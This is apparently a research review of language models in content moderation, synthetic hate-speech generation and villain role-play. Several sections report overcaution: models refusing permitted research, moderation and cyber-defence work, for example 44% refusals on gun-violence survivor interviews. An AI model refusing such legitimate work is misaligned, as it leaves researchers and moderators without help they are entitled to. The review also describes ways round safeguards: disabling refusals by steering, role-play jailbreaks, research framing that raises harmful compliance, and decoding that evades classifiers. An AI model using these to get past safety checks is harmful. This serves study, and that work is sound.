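The models flagged roughly the right number of sentences in long lists, but far too many when given single sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps a model estimate how many sentences are harmful, but not enough to identify which ones. For example, if a list of 200 posts contained 50 harmful ones, a model could flag 30 of those and 20 harmless posts and still report the correct total. That would be enough for a researcher who only wants the prevalence of abuse, but a moderator would leave 20 harmful posts up and take 20 harmless ones down.

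Smaller batches should therefore help a moderator catch more harmful posts, but they should also produce more false alarms and cost more to run. Running the same batch in two different orders might also help, since a post near the end of one list would be near the beginning of the other.

The lists were artificial, with unrelated sentences of which at most half were harmful, whereas every post in the labelling prompt is hateful. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also didn't count refusals separately. Their instructions for long lists told the model to output nothing if it was unsure, so an empty reply could mean that the model had found nothing or had refused.

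### Four kinds of failure

These experiments involve errors that a single accuracy score would lump together:

| Failure | What the moderator receives | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | An apology, an error code or a lecture where a label should be | The share of permitted items without a usable label, with partial refusals counted separately |
| Missing | A harmful post marked harmless | The share of harmful posts that the model passed |
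| Over-flagging | A harmless post marked harmful | The share of harmless posts that the model flagged |
| Drifting from the user's policy | A label that fits the model's own idea of harm but not the platform's | Whether the labels change correctly when the policy changes |

Evaluators can misjudge a model's labelling accuracy if they score refusals as labels. A model that refuses to label abusive posts will appear to be good at catching them if refusals count as "harmful", and will appear to miss them if refusals count as "harmless".

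Drift is the hardest to spot because each wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake. For example, the annotation prompt in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) requires separate labels for offensive language and hate speech. Its example is a cheerful tweet about getting an apartment that contains the word "bitch", and the correct answer is "offensive, not hate speech". A model that applies a broader definition of hate speech would mislabel this tweet and every other tweet like it.

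Models also often differ markedly in whether they label the same content as hateful, according to a summary of earlier work in *xList-Hate* (2026). A platform that changes models may therefore change its moderation policy in practice without editing the written policy.

### Do models follow the policy they are given?

Models follow the definition they are given to some extent. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) reports that when researchers gave models definitions that didn't match the task, the models flagged more or fewer posts to fit the supplied definition. Results ranged from 61.6% with a definition of toxicity in gaming to 78.4% with one of hate speech on Twitter, while the choice of model made a difference of only about 5% on average.

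But a mismatched definition of toxicity sometimes worked better than the correct one, apparently because it was closer to the model's own concept. The models were about as confident with wrong definitions as with right ones, and the narrowest definition produced the highest confidence. A moderator therefore can't use a model's confidence to tell whether it has understood the policy.

The wording of moderation rules can also affect accuracy. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) compares several ways of writing the same rules. Even in the most capable models tested, accuracy on hate was about five points higher when the rules were written in a style meant for human annotators than in a more structured format. Average accuracy over all categories hardly differed, so the difference shows only in the per-category results.

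Demonstrations can also correct drift. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on toxic comments appears in the first section, tested this with a user who wants to allow toxic comments but still block spam and negative posts. They put a few toxic comments labelled "benign" into the prompt, along with up to 128 demonstrations of the other categories. One or two relabelled comments were enough when the prompt contained little else, but as more of the other demonstrations were added, Llama-3.1-8B went back to blocking toxic comments. With four or more relabelled comments, it followed the user's rule reliably. With eight and a written definition, it did so about 99% of the time, even among 128 other demonstrations.

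This suggests that a moderator should check how often each exception appears in a long prompt. If only one or two of 200 demonstrations cover veiled threats, the others may outweigh them, and a written rule is an easy safeguard.

Tests of over-flagging can easily miss drift. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), a study that includes GPT-5, takes comments from three datasets that separately define hate speech, offensiveness and toxicity, and labels them all "toxic". This is convenient for finding general over-sensitivity, but it removes the differences between policies that a moderator cares about. In the same study, models didn't always return reasoning, even with reasoning switched on, so a moderator can't count on an explanation to show which policy the model used.

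### Moderation with many demonstrations

The published work closest to the labelling prompt is on advertisements for drugs, weapons, forged documents and other illicit goods. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) gave six small open models up to 128 labelled posts from Twitter and search engines, and gave Mistral-7B up to 200. They also fine-tuned Mistral on 4,480 labelled posts for comparison.

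| Mistral-7B's training or prompt | Illicit posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 128 demonstrations | 95.5% | 7.3% |
| 200 demonstrations | 94.7% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuned on 4,480 posts | 98.8% | 8.2% |

Mistral did not refuse or flag everything when the prompt contained 200 demonstrations. Going from 128 to 200 demonstrations reduced its false alarms, but it missed a few more illicit posts. When the models chose between "illicit" and "benign", most of the improvement came within the first 32 demonstrations. With 13 categories, they were still improving at 128, which supports using long prompts when a policy has many labels.

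Most of the benefit of the demonstrations came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues removed the labels from 32 demonstrations and left only the posts, the share of harmless posts that Mistral flagged rose from 8% to 42%, and its overall performance was worse than with no demonstrations. Mistral tended to call everything illicit when given the unlabelled posts, whereas the theory of hidden tasks implies only that such posts provide little information about the task. A defence that hid the labels but left the posts could therefore do more damage than one that removed both.

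Wu and colleagues also swapped the labels, so that "illicit" marked the harmless posts and "benign" the illicit ones. Mistral did badly with fewer than 16 demonstrations, but with 32 or more it did about as well as with the normal labels. Enough examples can evidently override the plain meaning of a word, at least when there are only two labels, which is encouraging for a platform whose categories differ from the model's own.

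Another test gives an idea of what a filter might cost. Wu and colleagues gave Mistral 64 demonstrations, with or without any from the category it was about to judge:

| Category | No demonstrations | Demonstrations from other categories only | A few from this category included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 90.1% | 95.5% | 94.6% |
| Fraud | 51.2% | 87.8% | 93.8% |
| Weapons | 66.0% | 79.3% | 93.9% |
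| Surrogacy | 75.0% | 76.4% | 98.8% |

Leaving out the weapons advertisements lowered the share of illicit weapons posts that Mistral caught by about 15 percentage points, while leaving out the hacking examples did not lower the share of hacking posts it caught. A safety filter that deleted the most dangerous-looking demonstrations might therefore cause serious misses in some categories and have no noticeable effect in others.

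Mistral's labels also depended on the order of the demonstrations. It flagged more harmless posts when the illicit demonstrations came last. Putting the harmless demonstrations last reduced these false alarms but risked missing illicit posts. Dai and Patel found a similar effect with compliant answers. Mixing illicit and harmless demonstrations throughout the prompt avoids most of the problem.

Realistic posts are harder to label than the posts in these balanced test sets. On 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon, Zhang and colleagues' Llama model flagged 20% of harmless posts when it had 48 demonstrations from public datasets, and 22% when the demonstrations were Mastodon posts instead. When each Mastodon demonstration also included a short reason for its label, the model flagged only 2% of harmless posts, but the share of harmful posts it caught fell from 84% to 80%. Another language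 model wrote the reasons, so they took little work to produce.

### Refusals and newer models

These results don't measure how often a model refuses to label harmful posts, because Zhang and colleagues restricted the output to the permitted labels and the software always returned the most probable one. A model that would otherwise have refused would still have had to choose a label, so its refusal might have appeared only as a wrong answer. Many moderation systems use the same technique, which prevents visible refusals but doesn't necessarily fix their cause.

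Refusals could have played a larger part in the study by Wu and colleagues. Gemma 2B failed to return a valid label in up to 59% of cases, and they dropped it from the study. They don't say whether it refused, rambled or got the format wrong, all of which are plausible for a model this small.

| Study | Task | Models | Demonstrations | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Im and colleagues | Polite rewriting | GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and seven open models, including Mixtral 8×7B, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B | None | Counted, together with partial refusals |
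| Ghorbanpour and Fraser | Finding harmful sentences | Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | One short worked example in long lists | Not counted separately |
| Zhang and colleagues | Labelling | Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 0 to 192 | Ruled out by the software |
| Wu and colleagues | Labelling | Six small open models | 0 to 200 | Not separated from other invalid replies |

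Almost all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and most are far smaller than the ones companies now sell. Zhang and colleagues considered newer releases of the same three model families in July 2025 but kept the older ones, because the new ones either didn't suit their set-up or brought no significant gain. Experiments on commercial models have used fewer examples. *Something Just Like TRuST* gave GPT-4o at most six demonstrations, and the model needed at least three to detect toxicity better than it did with none. Majumdar and colleagues did give about a hundred moderated posts to a much newer model, Gemini 3.5, but they were testing its accuracy.

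A limited search found no experiment that measures how often a current commercial model refuses when given a hundred or more labelled harmful posts. The refusal rates for rewriting are a poor substitute because a rewrite, unlike a label, has to preserve the meaning of an abusive post, so refusals to label could well be rarer. Testing a single post with no demonstrations also can't show what happens when a prompt contains 200 demonstrations.

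## Experiments on writing harmful text for classifiers and fiction

When a model labels a harmful post, the label it writes, such as "threat", is harmless. But someone building a toxicity classifier may need new threats to train it on, and a novelist may need a villain who makes threats. Both need the model to write text that looks like what safety training teaches it to avoid.

### How ToxiGen turned posts into more posts

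Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, wanted examples of hate that contains no slurs or swearing. Classifiers of the time often missed such text, yet flagged harmless sentences that merely mentioned a minority. The team used GPT-3 to write both kinds of sentence about 13 minority groups:

1. They collected subtly hateful sentences about each group from hate forums and Reddit, and neutral or positive ones from blogs and news articles.
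2. They put several sentences of one kind about one group into a prompt, and GPT-3 continued with a similar sentence.
3. They read through the results, added the best to their collection and repeated the process. For the harmless sentences, this gave them 20 to 50 examples per group.
4. They used these collections as prompts to produce 274,186 statements, about half of them toxic.

This is a small version of the generation prompt from the first section. Unlabelled posts don't specify a task, but a model trained mainly to predict text tends to continue a list with another item. GPT-3 also produced toxic text easily, so the team didn't have to get past refusals.

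For 14,174 of the statements, they added a method called ALICE, which sets GPT-3 against an existing toxicity classifier. It scores each possible next word like this:

score = λ_L · log p_LM + λ_C · log p_CLF

Here p_LM is the probability GPT-3 gives the word, and p_CLF is the probability the classifier gives to the *wrong* label for the sentence so far. The weights λ_L and λ_C were both 0.5. Suppose GPT-3 is writing a hateful sentence and gives two words equal probability, but the classifier would rate the sentence 80% likely to be harmless with the first word and 20% with the second. ALICE then gives the first word twice the weight of the second. ALICE therefore tends to produce hateful sentences that the classifier misses, which the classifier's builder needs for further training.

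In a sample of 792 ToxiGen statements, 90% could pass as human writing, and annotators judged 94.5% of the toxic ones to be hate speech. Training existing classifiers further on ToxiGen improved their performance by 7–19% on three human-written datasets. This doesn't show that the extra data helped as much as the same number of real posts would have.

### What safety-trained models write instead

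Later models have had refusal training. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much hate speech several of them would still write. The researchers had GPT-4o read hateful posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and describe their likely authors. They added ordinary characters from a public collection, then chose 2,285 characters from the combined set who differed as much as possible.

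Each prompt asked for a short monologue, supposedly for a novel, in which a character gave positive or negative views of one of 34 groups. Eight models received the same 155,380 prompts, half of which asked for negative views. Six automated judges then voted on each reply, and four votes were enough to label it "hate". The last column below is an upper limit, calculated by assuming that every hateful reply came from a request for negative views.

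| Model | Prompts that got a usable reply | Usable replies judged hateful | Hateful texts per 100 requests for negative views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 71.4% | 15.2% | 22 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 67.1% | 17.5% | 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.7% | 15.3% | 27 |
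| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 18.7% | 37 |

GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek replied about equally often, but DeepSeek's replies were four times as likely to be hateful. Refusals can't explain the difference, so GPT-4o mini probably softened its monologues. How much it softened them is unclear, because a character can hold a negative view of a group without expressing it as hate speech.

The models also refused requests that asked for nothing hateful. Claude 3 Haiku gave 19,130 usable replies, while 77,690 prompts asked for *positive* views. Even if every usable reply had answered one of those prompts, about three-quarters of them would have received no usable reply. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure is at least 60%. Some of the characters were bigots, which may have contributed to the refusals, but positive statements about a group pose little danger even when a bigoted character makes them. These are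 small or older models, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Simply collecting whatever the models produce will therefore give a skewed dataset. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, notes that synthetic abuse often reflects each model's safety constraints, including a tendency to avoid certain kinds of harm. *ToxiGAN* (2026), which proposes a different way to generate toxic training data, suggests that safety training may stop language models from writing truly toxic samples, even with customised prompts.

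### Variety without refusals

Obstacles can remain even when a model doesn't refuse. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) disabled refusals in open models by altering the models' internal activity. They asked these models to rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones, then used the pairs to train detoxifiers, which do the reverse.

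The generators produced the requested text, but it was repetitive. Qwen3-32B used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. The human data contained 390 different insults, and the synthetic versions built from the same neutral sentences contained 293 to 367.

The team scored the resulting detoxifiers on a combined measure of politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. The one trained on human data scored 0.481, and those trained on synthetic versions of the same sentences scored 0.428 to 0.459. Those trained on synthetic data generated from negative reviews scored 0.322 to 0.362.

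The figures only partly support Pletenev and colleagues' view that the narrow vocabulary was to blame. One set based on reviews had 386 different insults, almost as many as the human data, but the detoxifier trained on it still scored just 0.338. The bigger problem was probably that adding abuse to an already negative review often changed its meaning. The experiment does show that removing refusals isn't enough to make synthetic abuse as useful as human-written abuse.

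Giving the model a character to play seems to make its texts more varied. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o mini, the average distance in meaning between two texts rose from 0.42 with direct requests to 0.58 with characters, on a scale where 0 means the same meaning. Human readers judged 59% of a sample of PersonaHate texts to be written by people, and rated the sample 4.06 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.47 for real posts.

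*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard classifier, warns that generated prompts tend to be more grammatical and explicit than real ones, so a classifier may learn to recognise machine writing instead of harm. Its remedy is to copy the length, tone and vocabulary of realistic requests in both the harmful and the harmless examples, so that the classifier can't use style to tell them apart.

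### Synthetic against human training data

PersonaHate allows a fairly close comparison because two of the classifiers use the same base model, RoBERTa. One was trained on hate speech people wrote over four rounds of data collection, and the other on 67,452 PersonaHate texts. A third version was trained on the human data and then on PersonaHate. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, and the last column averages the published scores on three datasets of real posts.

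| RoBERTa's training data | Test of machine-written posts | Tests of human-written posts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| PersonaHate | 87.1 | 70.4 |
| Human, then PersonaHate | 87.8 | 73.8 |

Across all four tests, PersonaHate raised the human-trained classifier's average from 75.2 to 77.3. Its average on human-written posts didn't change, so the whole gain came from machine-written ones. That improvement would be valuable to a platform worried about automated hate campaigns, but it might not be noticeable on a platform where users write the hateful posts themselves.

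Models with less prior exposure to hate speech gained more. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on the same three human-written tests rose from 68.2 to 75.9 after training on PersonaHate. But these tests leave out posts that annotators labelled merely "offensive", so they don't measure whether the models learned the finer distinctions in a moderation policy.

Synthetic data seems most useful when a new target of hate appears and nobody has collected real examples yet. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 labelled texts about six newer targets, such as vaccines and the war in Ukraine. Training on these texts raised Llama's F1 on a separate benchmark of the same targets from 61.0 to 76.7, ahead of GPT-4o mini at 69.8.

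If a builder already has some real posts, repeating them may be an easier option than generating new ones. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) cites earlier work by Casula and Tonelli in which repeating examples from the scarcer category sometimes worked about as well as adding generated data. Anyone who wants to justify generating thousands of hateful posts should compare the two methods first.

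None of these generation experiments put 200 hateful posts into a prompt. PersonaHate's prompts contained no example posts, so its refusal rates don't measure how a long list of abuse affects a safety-trained model's willingness to write more.

### Villains who lose their cunning

PersonaHate's prompts also offer some evidence about fiction, since each asked for a character's monologue. But the monologues were about real groups, which makes them harder to defend than a villain's threats against an invented detective. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary villains, using scenes from published stories.

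They divided 800 characters equally into four moral types. Each model received a character profile and a scene, with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A language model then looked for lapses in character, gave each a severity from 1 to 5, and calculated a score:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T

D is the total severity of the lapses, D_m is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks four times and has lapses of severity 3 and 2 gets 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8. The three right-hand columns show models running without step-by-step reasoning.

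| Type of character | Average of all models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 | 3.39 | 3.23 | 3.15 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 3.43 | 3.08 | 2.98 |
| Egoist | 2.71 | 2.93 | 2.63 | 2.53 |
| Villain | 2.62 | 2.80 | 2.48 | 2.43 |

Scores fall most between flawed heroes and egoists, so models have trouble with selfish characters even without malice. Reasoning didn't help the seven models that could run with or without it, which averaged 2.59 for villains without reasoning and 2.57 with it.

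In one scene, two scheming fantasy rulers try to outwit each other. GLM-4.6, which had the highest villain score at 2.96, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on, wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. A novelist would call the Claude version weaker because it is cruder and more openly hostile. Measuring "softening" by toxicity alone would miss this kind of failure, since a toxicity classifier wouldn't score the Claude version as softer.

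Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness. They argue that the decline is largest in the most safety-trained models, with the Claude models as their main example. The evidence for this second claim is thin, because Claude Opus 4.1 lost 0.75 points between paragons and villains and Grok 4 Fast lost nearly as much, 0.72. Models also struggled with some virtues. Paragons described as loyal lost slightly more points on average (3.43) than villains described as cruel (3.33). The study reports no refusal counts, so it can't show how often a writer would get no scene.

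### Weakened on purpose, or badly written?

A model might play a villain poorly because of its safety training or because it lacks skill. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes by comparing versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from before and after preference training. Each scene had three characters and ran for 18 turns, and GPT-4o scored the results. A scene counted as "immoral" if at least two of its characters were.

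| Measure | Version of OLMo | Mostly moral scenes | Mostly immoral scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the characters | Before preference training | 15.88 | 13.44 |
| Faithfulness to the characters | After | 16.67 | 7.01 |
| Overall score | Before | 19.70 | 15.37 |
| Overall score | After | 25.42 | 17.79 |

Preference training made the immoral scenes better stories overall but nearly halved their faithfulness to the characters. The immoral scenes already scored about four points lower overall before this training, so the training can't explain the whole gap. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that conflict and manipulation may be harder to write.

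They also found that models could do better without any further training. Their method runs the model twice for every word, once with the full character profile and once with a profile stripped of its immoral parts, and combines the results:

z̃ = z_full + α(z_full − z_clean)

Each z is the logarithm of a word's probability under that profile. The team set α to 1, so if a word is twice as likely with the full profile as with the clean one, the method doubles its weight again. Faithfulness in the mostly immoral scenes rose from 6.39 to 14.38 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 for Mistral-Small, so the models evidently had much of the skill but weren't using it.

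The better villains were only slightly more dangerous, at least as measured by Llama Guard 4, a guard classifier that flagged 0.30% of Qwen's lines in the immoral scenes before the change and 0.69% after. Mistral's rate rose from 0.22% to 0.50%. The classifier checked lines one at a time, so it wouldn't detect a villain who slowly wins the reader over to a hateful idea.

Both studies use short scenes, but a novelist may supply hundreds of pages. A manuscript could help the model write a villain, because it shows how he talks and schemes instead of just listing "manipulative" among his traits. It could also trigger a defence that reacts to the amount of violence. Scores on 18-turn scenes can't establish either effect.

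### What the text can do outside the task

People can also use a fictional frame when they want something other than fiction. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) describes role-play as a common jailbreak technique, in which the attacker gives the model a character who ignores safety rules. PersonaHate is a milder case, which used the novelist's prompt partly because it reduced refusals. The work had a legitimate purpose, but the prompt gave the model a different one, writing a novel.

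It is more useful to ask what someone could do with the text once it leaves the conversation. Four invented requests show how little the tone reveals:

| Requested text | Tone | Use outside the task |
|---|---|---|
| A kidnapper threatens a character in a novel | Menacing | Very little |
| The kidnapper calmly explains a working recipe for poison | Mild | Making the poison |
| Twenty posts full of slurs, to train a classifier | Hateful | Harassing people |
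| Twenty polite posts implying that a group is inferior, for the same classifier | Mild | Harassing people, with less chance of removal |

The kidnapper's threat is aimed at someone who doesn't exist, and a reader who wants to threaten a real person doesn't need a novelist's help. The recipe, however, works just as well outside the book. A scene can show the kidnapper's steady hands, the smell and the victim's growing fear without quantities or steps, so the writer loses almost nothing by leaving them out. Published rules already treat weapon recipes more strictly than threats, as the second section explained.

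A fictional demagogue's speech against a real ethnic group can also become propaganda as soon as someone copies it, while the same speech against an invented people is much less useful for that purpose. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to an assigned role, includes sample rules for a game villain that make a similar distinction. The villain may menace players through implication and consequences, but may not describe torture graphically or voice hatred that mirrors hatred of real groups. These rules suit a game better than a serious novel about racism, where the hatred has to be recognisable.

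ToxiGen reports that 98.2% of its statements contain no profanity or slurs, although half of them came from prompts meant to produce hate. A filter for ugly language would therefore pass most of the statements from those prompts and block the fictional kidnapper's dialogue.

The classifier builder's request is the hardest to settle because synthetic hateful posts that are varied, sound human and slip past existing filters are useful for both training classifiers and harassing people. Scale also matters, because a hundred thousand insults could swamp a small forum, even though one more would add little to what is already on the internet. PersonaHate's pipeline produced 109,788 texts that its judges labelled hateful. Generating the whole collection cost about $120 in fees and took some 40 hours on a graphics processor.

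Zhang and colleagues reply that the underlying models were already public, and that they released the data under responsible-use terms and without an open tool for generating hate. They concede that a ready-made pipeline may still add to the risk. A builder who can run Llama-3.1-8B doesn't need Claude to write the posts, which weakens the case for using a commercial model. But a harasser can run Llama as well, which also weakens the case for refusal.

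Builders of detoxifiers can sometimes avoid the problem by using a language model to generate only the harmless half of the data, so that the model reads abuse but doesn't have to write it. Pletenev and colleagues cite earlier work in which detoxifiers trained on real toxic posts and a model's polite rewrites performed about as well as those trained on fully human data. A builder who has no real posts about a new target still needs a person or a model to write the first few hundred.

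## Refusals, stated purpose and verified access in real use

Few researchers publish an account of a model refusing to help with their work. Most of the existing accounts come from studies with another aim, such as coding interview transcripts or grading other models' answers. Unlike most of the experiments described so far, these studies involved people with a real job to do, but their prompts were usually short.

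### Interviews with survivors of gun violence

Between 2013 and 2015, an anthropologist interviewed 21 Black men in the Washington area who had been admitted to a hospital with violent injuries. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used the transcripts to test whether language models could do part of the analysis. They asked two small open models from Meta, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, to list the themes in each passage. Human coders had each spent about 12 hours on the same task.

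The team ran 118 versions of the experiment, with different prompts and different ways of dividing the transcripts. The models refused an average of 44% of the requests, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between versions. For some of the men, refusals excluded as much as 65% of what they had described.

The models mostly refused on the grounds that the accounts of violence were too graphic. In some replies they declined to discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence", and in others they declined to sexualise the survivors. They almost always refused a passage containing the n-word, although the men weren't using it as an insult. They also often refused passages about race and sex, which were central subjects of the original research. Zhu and colleagues classified the refusals by keyword, so the ranking of reasons is rough. A refusal that only repeated the topic, "gun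 violence survivors", would have counted under both guns and violence.

Most of the prompts told the model that it was an anthropologist analysing interviews to understand what survivors had been through, but the model still often refused. The study doesn't compare refusal rates with and without this statement, so it doesn't show whether stating a research purpose reduced refusals.

It is hard to judge how much the refusals damaged the analysis. Versions with more refusals were not noticeably worse at matching the human coders' themes, and each model's first list covered all 11 of the coders' final themes in its best run. The men probably returned to the same subjects often enough for a model to find them in the passages it accepted. But if only one man mentioned an experience, and the model refused that passage, the experience would be missing from the analysis.

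None of this is evidence about long prompts, because the team cut most of the text into pieces of at most 256 tokens and gave whole interviews, which averaged about 11,500 words, only to the smaller model. Short pieces may even have made things worse, because a slur or a shooting looks more alarming without the conversation around it, but nobody tested that.

Both models date from 2024 and are very small by current standards. The team ran them on university servers to protect the interviews and lacked the computing power for larger ones. Other researchers with confidential material will face the same choice, and the refusal rates of the newest commercial models won't matter to those who can't send their data to a company.

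### When a model grades harmful exchanges

A small case from red-team analysis involves much newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and studied how the models refused. Sorting the 3,200 replies by hand would have taken too long, so they had GPT-5.5 do it. The prompt contained about 6,000 tokens of instructions and 25 worked examples, each with a harmful request, a model's reply and the correct annotation. It is structured like the labelling prompt but is shorter.

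GPT-5.5 failed to classify 17 of the 3,200 replies (0.5%), which Li and colleagues attributed to refusals. They then used the same prompt to have Claude Opus 4.8 classify 100 replies that humans had also annotated. Anthropic's content filter blocked five of them. Three contained the same request for malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency. The other two were about releasing a large amount of carbon monoxide and attacking a city with drones.

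The malware request also appears among the 25 worked examples, so it was in all 100 prompts. Since 95 got through, the filter can't have been blocking every prompt that contained the request. It seems to have reacted to the exchange that Claude had to judge, or to that exchange combined with the examples. The content of the replies can't explain most of the blocks, because four of the five replies were refusals.

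This result is mildly encouraging for moderators, because 25 harmful demonstrations did not trigger the filter by themselves and none of the five blocked items was about hate. But 25 is far fewer than 200, and the assistant had complied in only one of the examples, so the prompt looked much less like a many-shot jailbreak than an analyst's log of successful attacks would.

The losses were also selective. An analyst whose logs were all about malware or weapons could lose far more than 5%, and the missing items would be the most serious ones.

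Li and colleagues also give analysts a reason to check how their software recognises refusals. GPT-4o apologised in 94% of its refusals, but GPT-5.3 did so in only 4%, so a program that searches replies for "I'm sorry" would have caught most of GPT-4o's refusals and missed nearly all of GPT-5.3's. In 39% of refusals across all the models, the reply supplied a safer substitute for what the user had asked for. A program that doesn't check for this could save the substitute as the requested result.

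### Length as a reason for refusing

A model may refuse a long, harmful prompt because of its length rather than the harm. The audit *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* asked models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of these requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. GPT-4.1 gave length as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.

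Those shares suggest that refusals for other reasons made up about 1.2% of GPT-4.1's replies and 1.1% of GPT-5's. Nearly all the difference between the two models' refusal rates would then come from refusals related to length. Someone who looked only at the totals might conclude that GPT-5 was three times as tolerant of sensitive subjects.

The stated reason for a refusal may not be the real one, however. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China because it was "very long, detailed, and sensitive". The page was longer than about 97% of the others, but the model had repeated longer ones more than 380 times. From mid-August, the auditors cut any text refused for length to its first 19,000 characters, close to the collection's median length, and tried again. Some of the shortened requests succeeded, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused others again, still citing length.

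At 100 characters per post, the 200 posts in the labelling prompt come to 20,000 characters, about as long as the median page. But the audit asked models to reproduce the whole text, while a moderator wants only a label for each post. A model that refuses to copy 20,000 characters may still accept them as input. The audit is therefore a reason for evaluators to test harmless prompts of the same length, but it doesn't show how often length would interfere with a labelling task.

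The audit also shows that a moderator who gets an answer once may be refused when sending the same prompt again. GPT-4.1 had not refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" before, but when the auditors sent it another 100 times, the model refused 75 times. It never refused a control page about skilled workers.

Some of the other refusals in the audit are more like the problems extremism researchers face. GPT-5 wouldn't repeat the page "Ethnic stereotype" because it contained derogatory stereotypes, and offered a neutral summary instead. The page mentions those stereotypes to describe them, and a researcher who needs the exact words can't use a summary.

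The auditors also ran the pages through OpenAI's Moderation API, which receives only the text, not the task. It flagged 2.4% of the pages, 81.5% of those for violence. The flagged pages included an account of the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and their daughter, and descriptions of television police dramas. A company that used this tool to block prompts would probably block a lot of history and journalism.

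### Claiming to be authorised

When a model refuses, it is natural to explain who you are. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a setting where every user had a legitimate purpose. It analysed 2,390 single-prompt conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, with Llama refusing least (6.6%) and Claude most (19.5%).

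The researchers looked for 11 security keywords, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and for phrases suggesting that the user had permission, such as "blue team" (the defenders) or "authorized":

| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| With a security keyword | 30.5% |
| Without a security keyword | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
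| With a keyword and a claim | 50.0% |
| With a keyword but no claim | 28.7% |

The models refused prompts with a keyword at 2.72 times the rate of prompts without one. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems (making them more difficult to attack), 34.3% about analysing malware, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9% about responding to incidents and none about analysing logs.

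Campbell and colleagues trained one program to predict the models' refusals from a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning, and another to predict them from the keywords and claims alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.827 and the second 0.572. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled an attack as a whole, rather than simply matching words. If so, a moderator can't expect to prevent refusals by deleting a few words, even in tasks where that is possible.

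The measured refusal rates are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching replies for set phrases, including "potentially malicious", so a helpful reply that called a file potentially malicious would have counted as a refusal. Such replies are most likely when the subject is malware. In a sample of 200 replies, this method counted 50% as refusals, while human judges counted 35%.

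The highest refusal rate in the table, 50%, also rests on very few prompts. The published percentages imply that about 118 prompts had a keyword and that only about ten of those also included a claim of authorisation, so the 50% would be five refusals out of ten.

There were more claims overall, about 130, but the definition of a claim was broad. It included "our network" and "competition", which a student might write without meaning to prove anything. Students may also have mentioned their role mainly when asking for something that sounded aggressive, in which case the request itself could explain the refusal.

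To separate the two, Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused prompts to remove the claim but keep the technical request. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or from roughly 29 refusals to 18. This is the best evidence that the claims increased refusals. But models can respond differently to the same prompt, and the study doesn't report how many of the original prompts would have succeeded on a second attempt. It is safer to conclude that claiming authorisation didn't reduce refusals by these three models, all from 2024, than that it made them nearly twice as likely to refuse.

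### Claiming to be a researcher

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, found the opposite effect with dangerous requests. It launched its benchmark at the United Nations on 1 July (Tech Against Terrorism, 2026). The first version graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, covering 152 ways terrorists could misuse AI, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that models gave usable information in 32% of cases, and in 42% when the question was framed as research.

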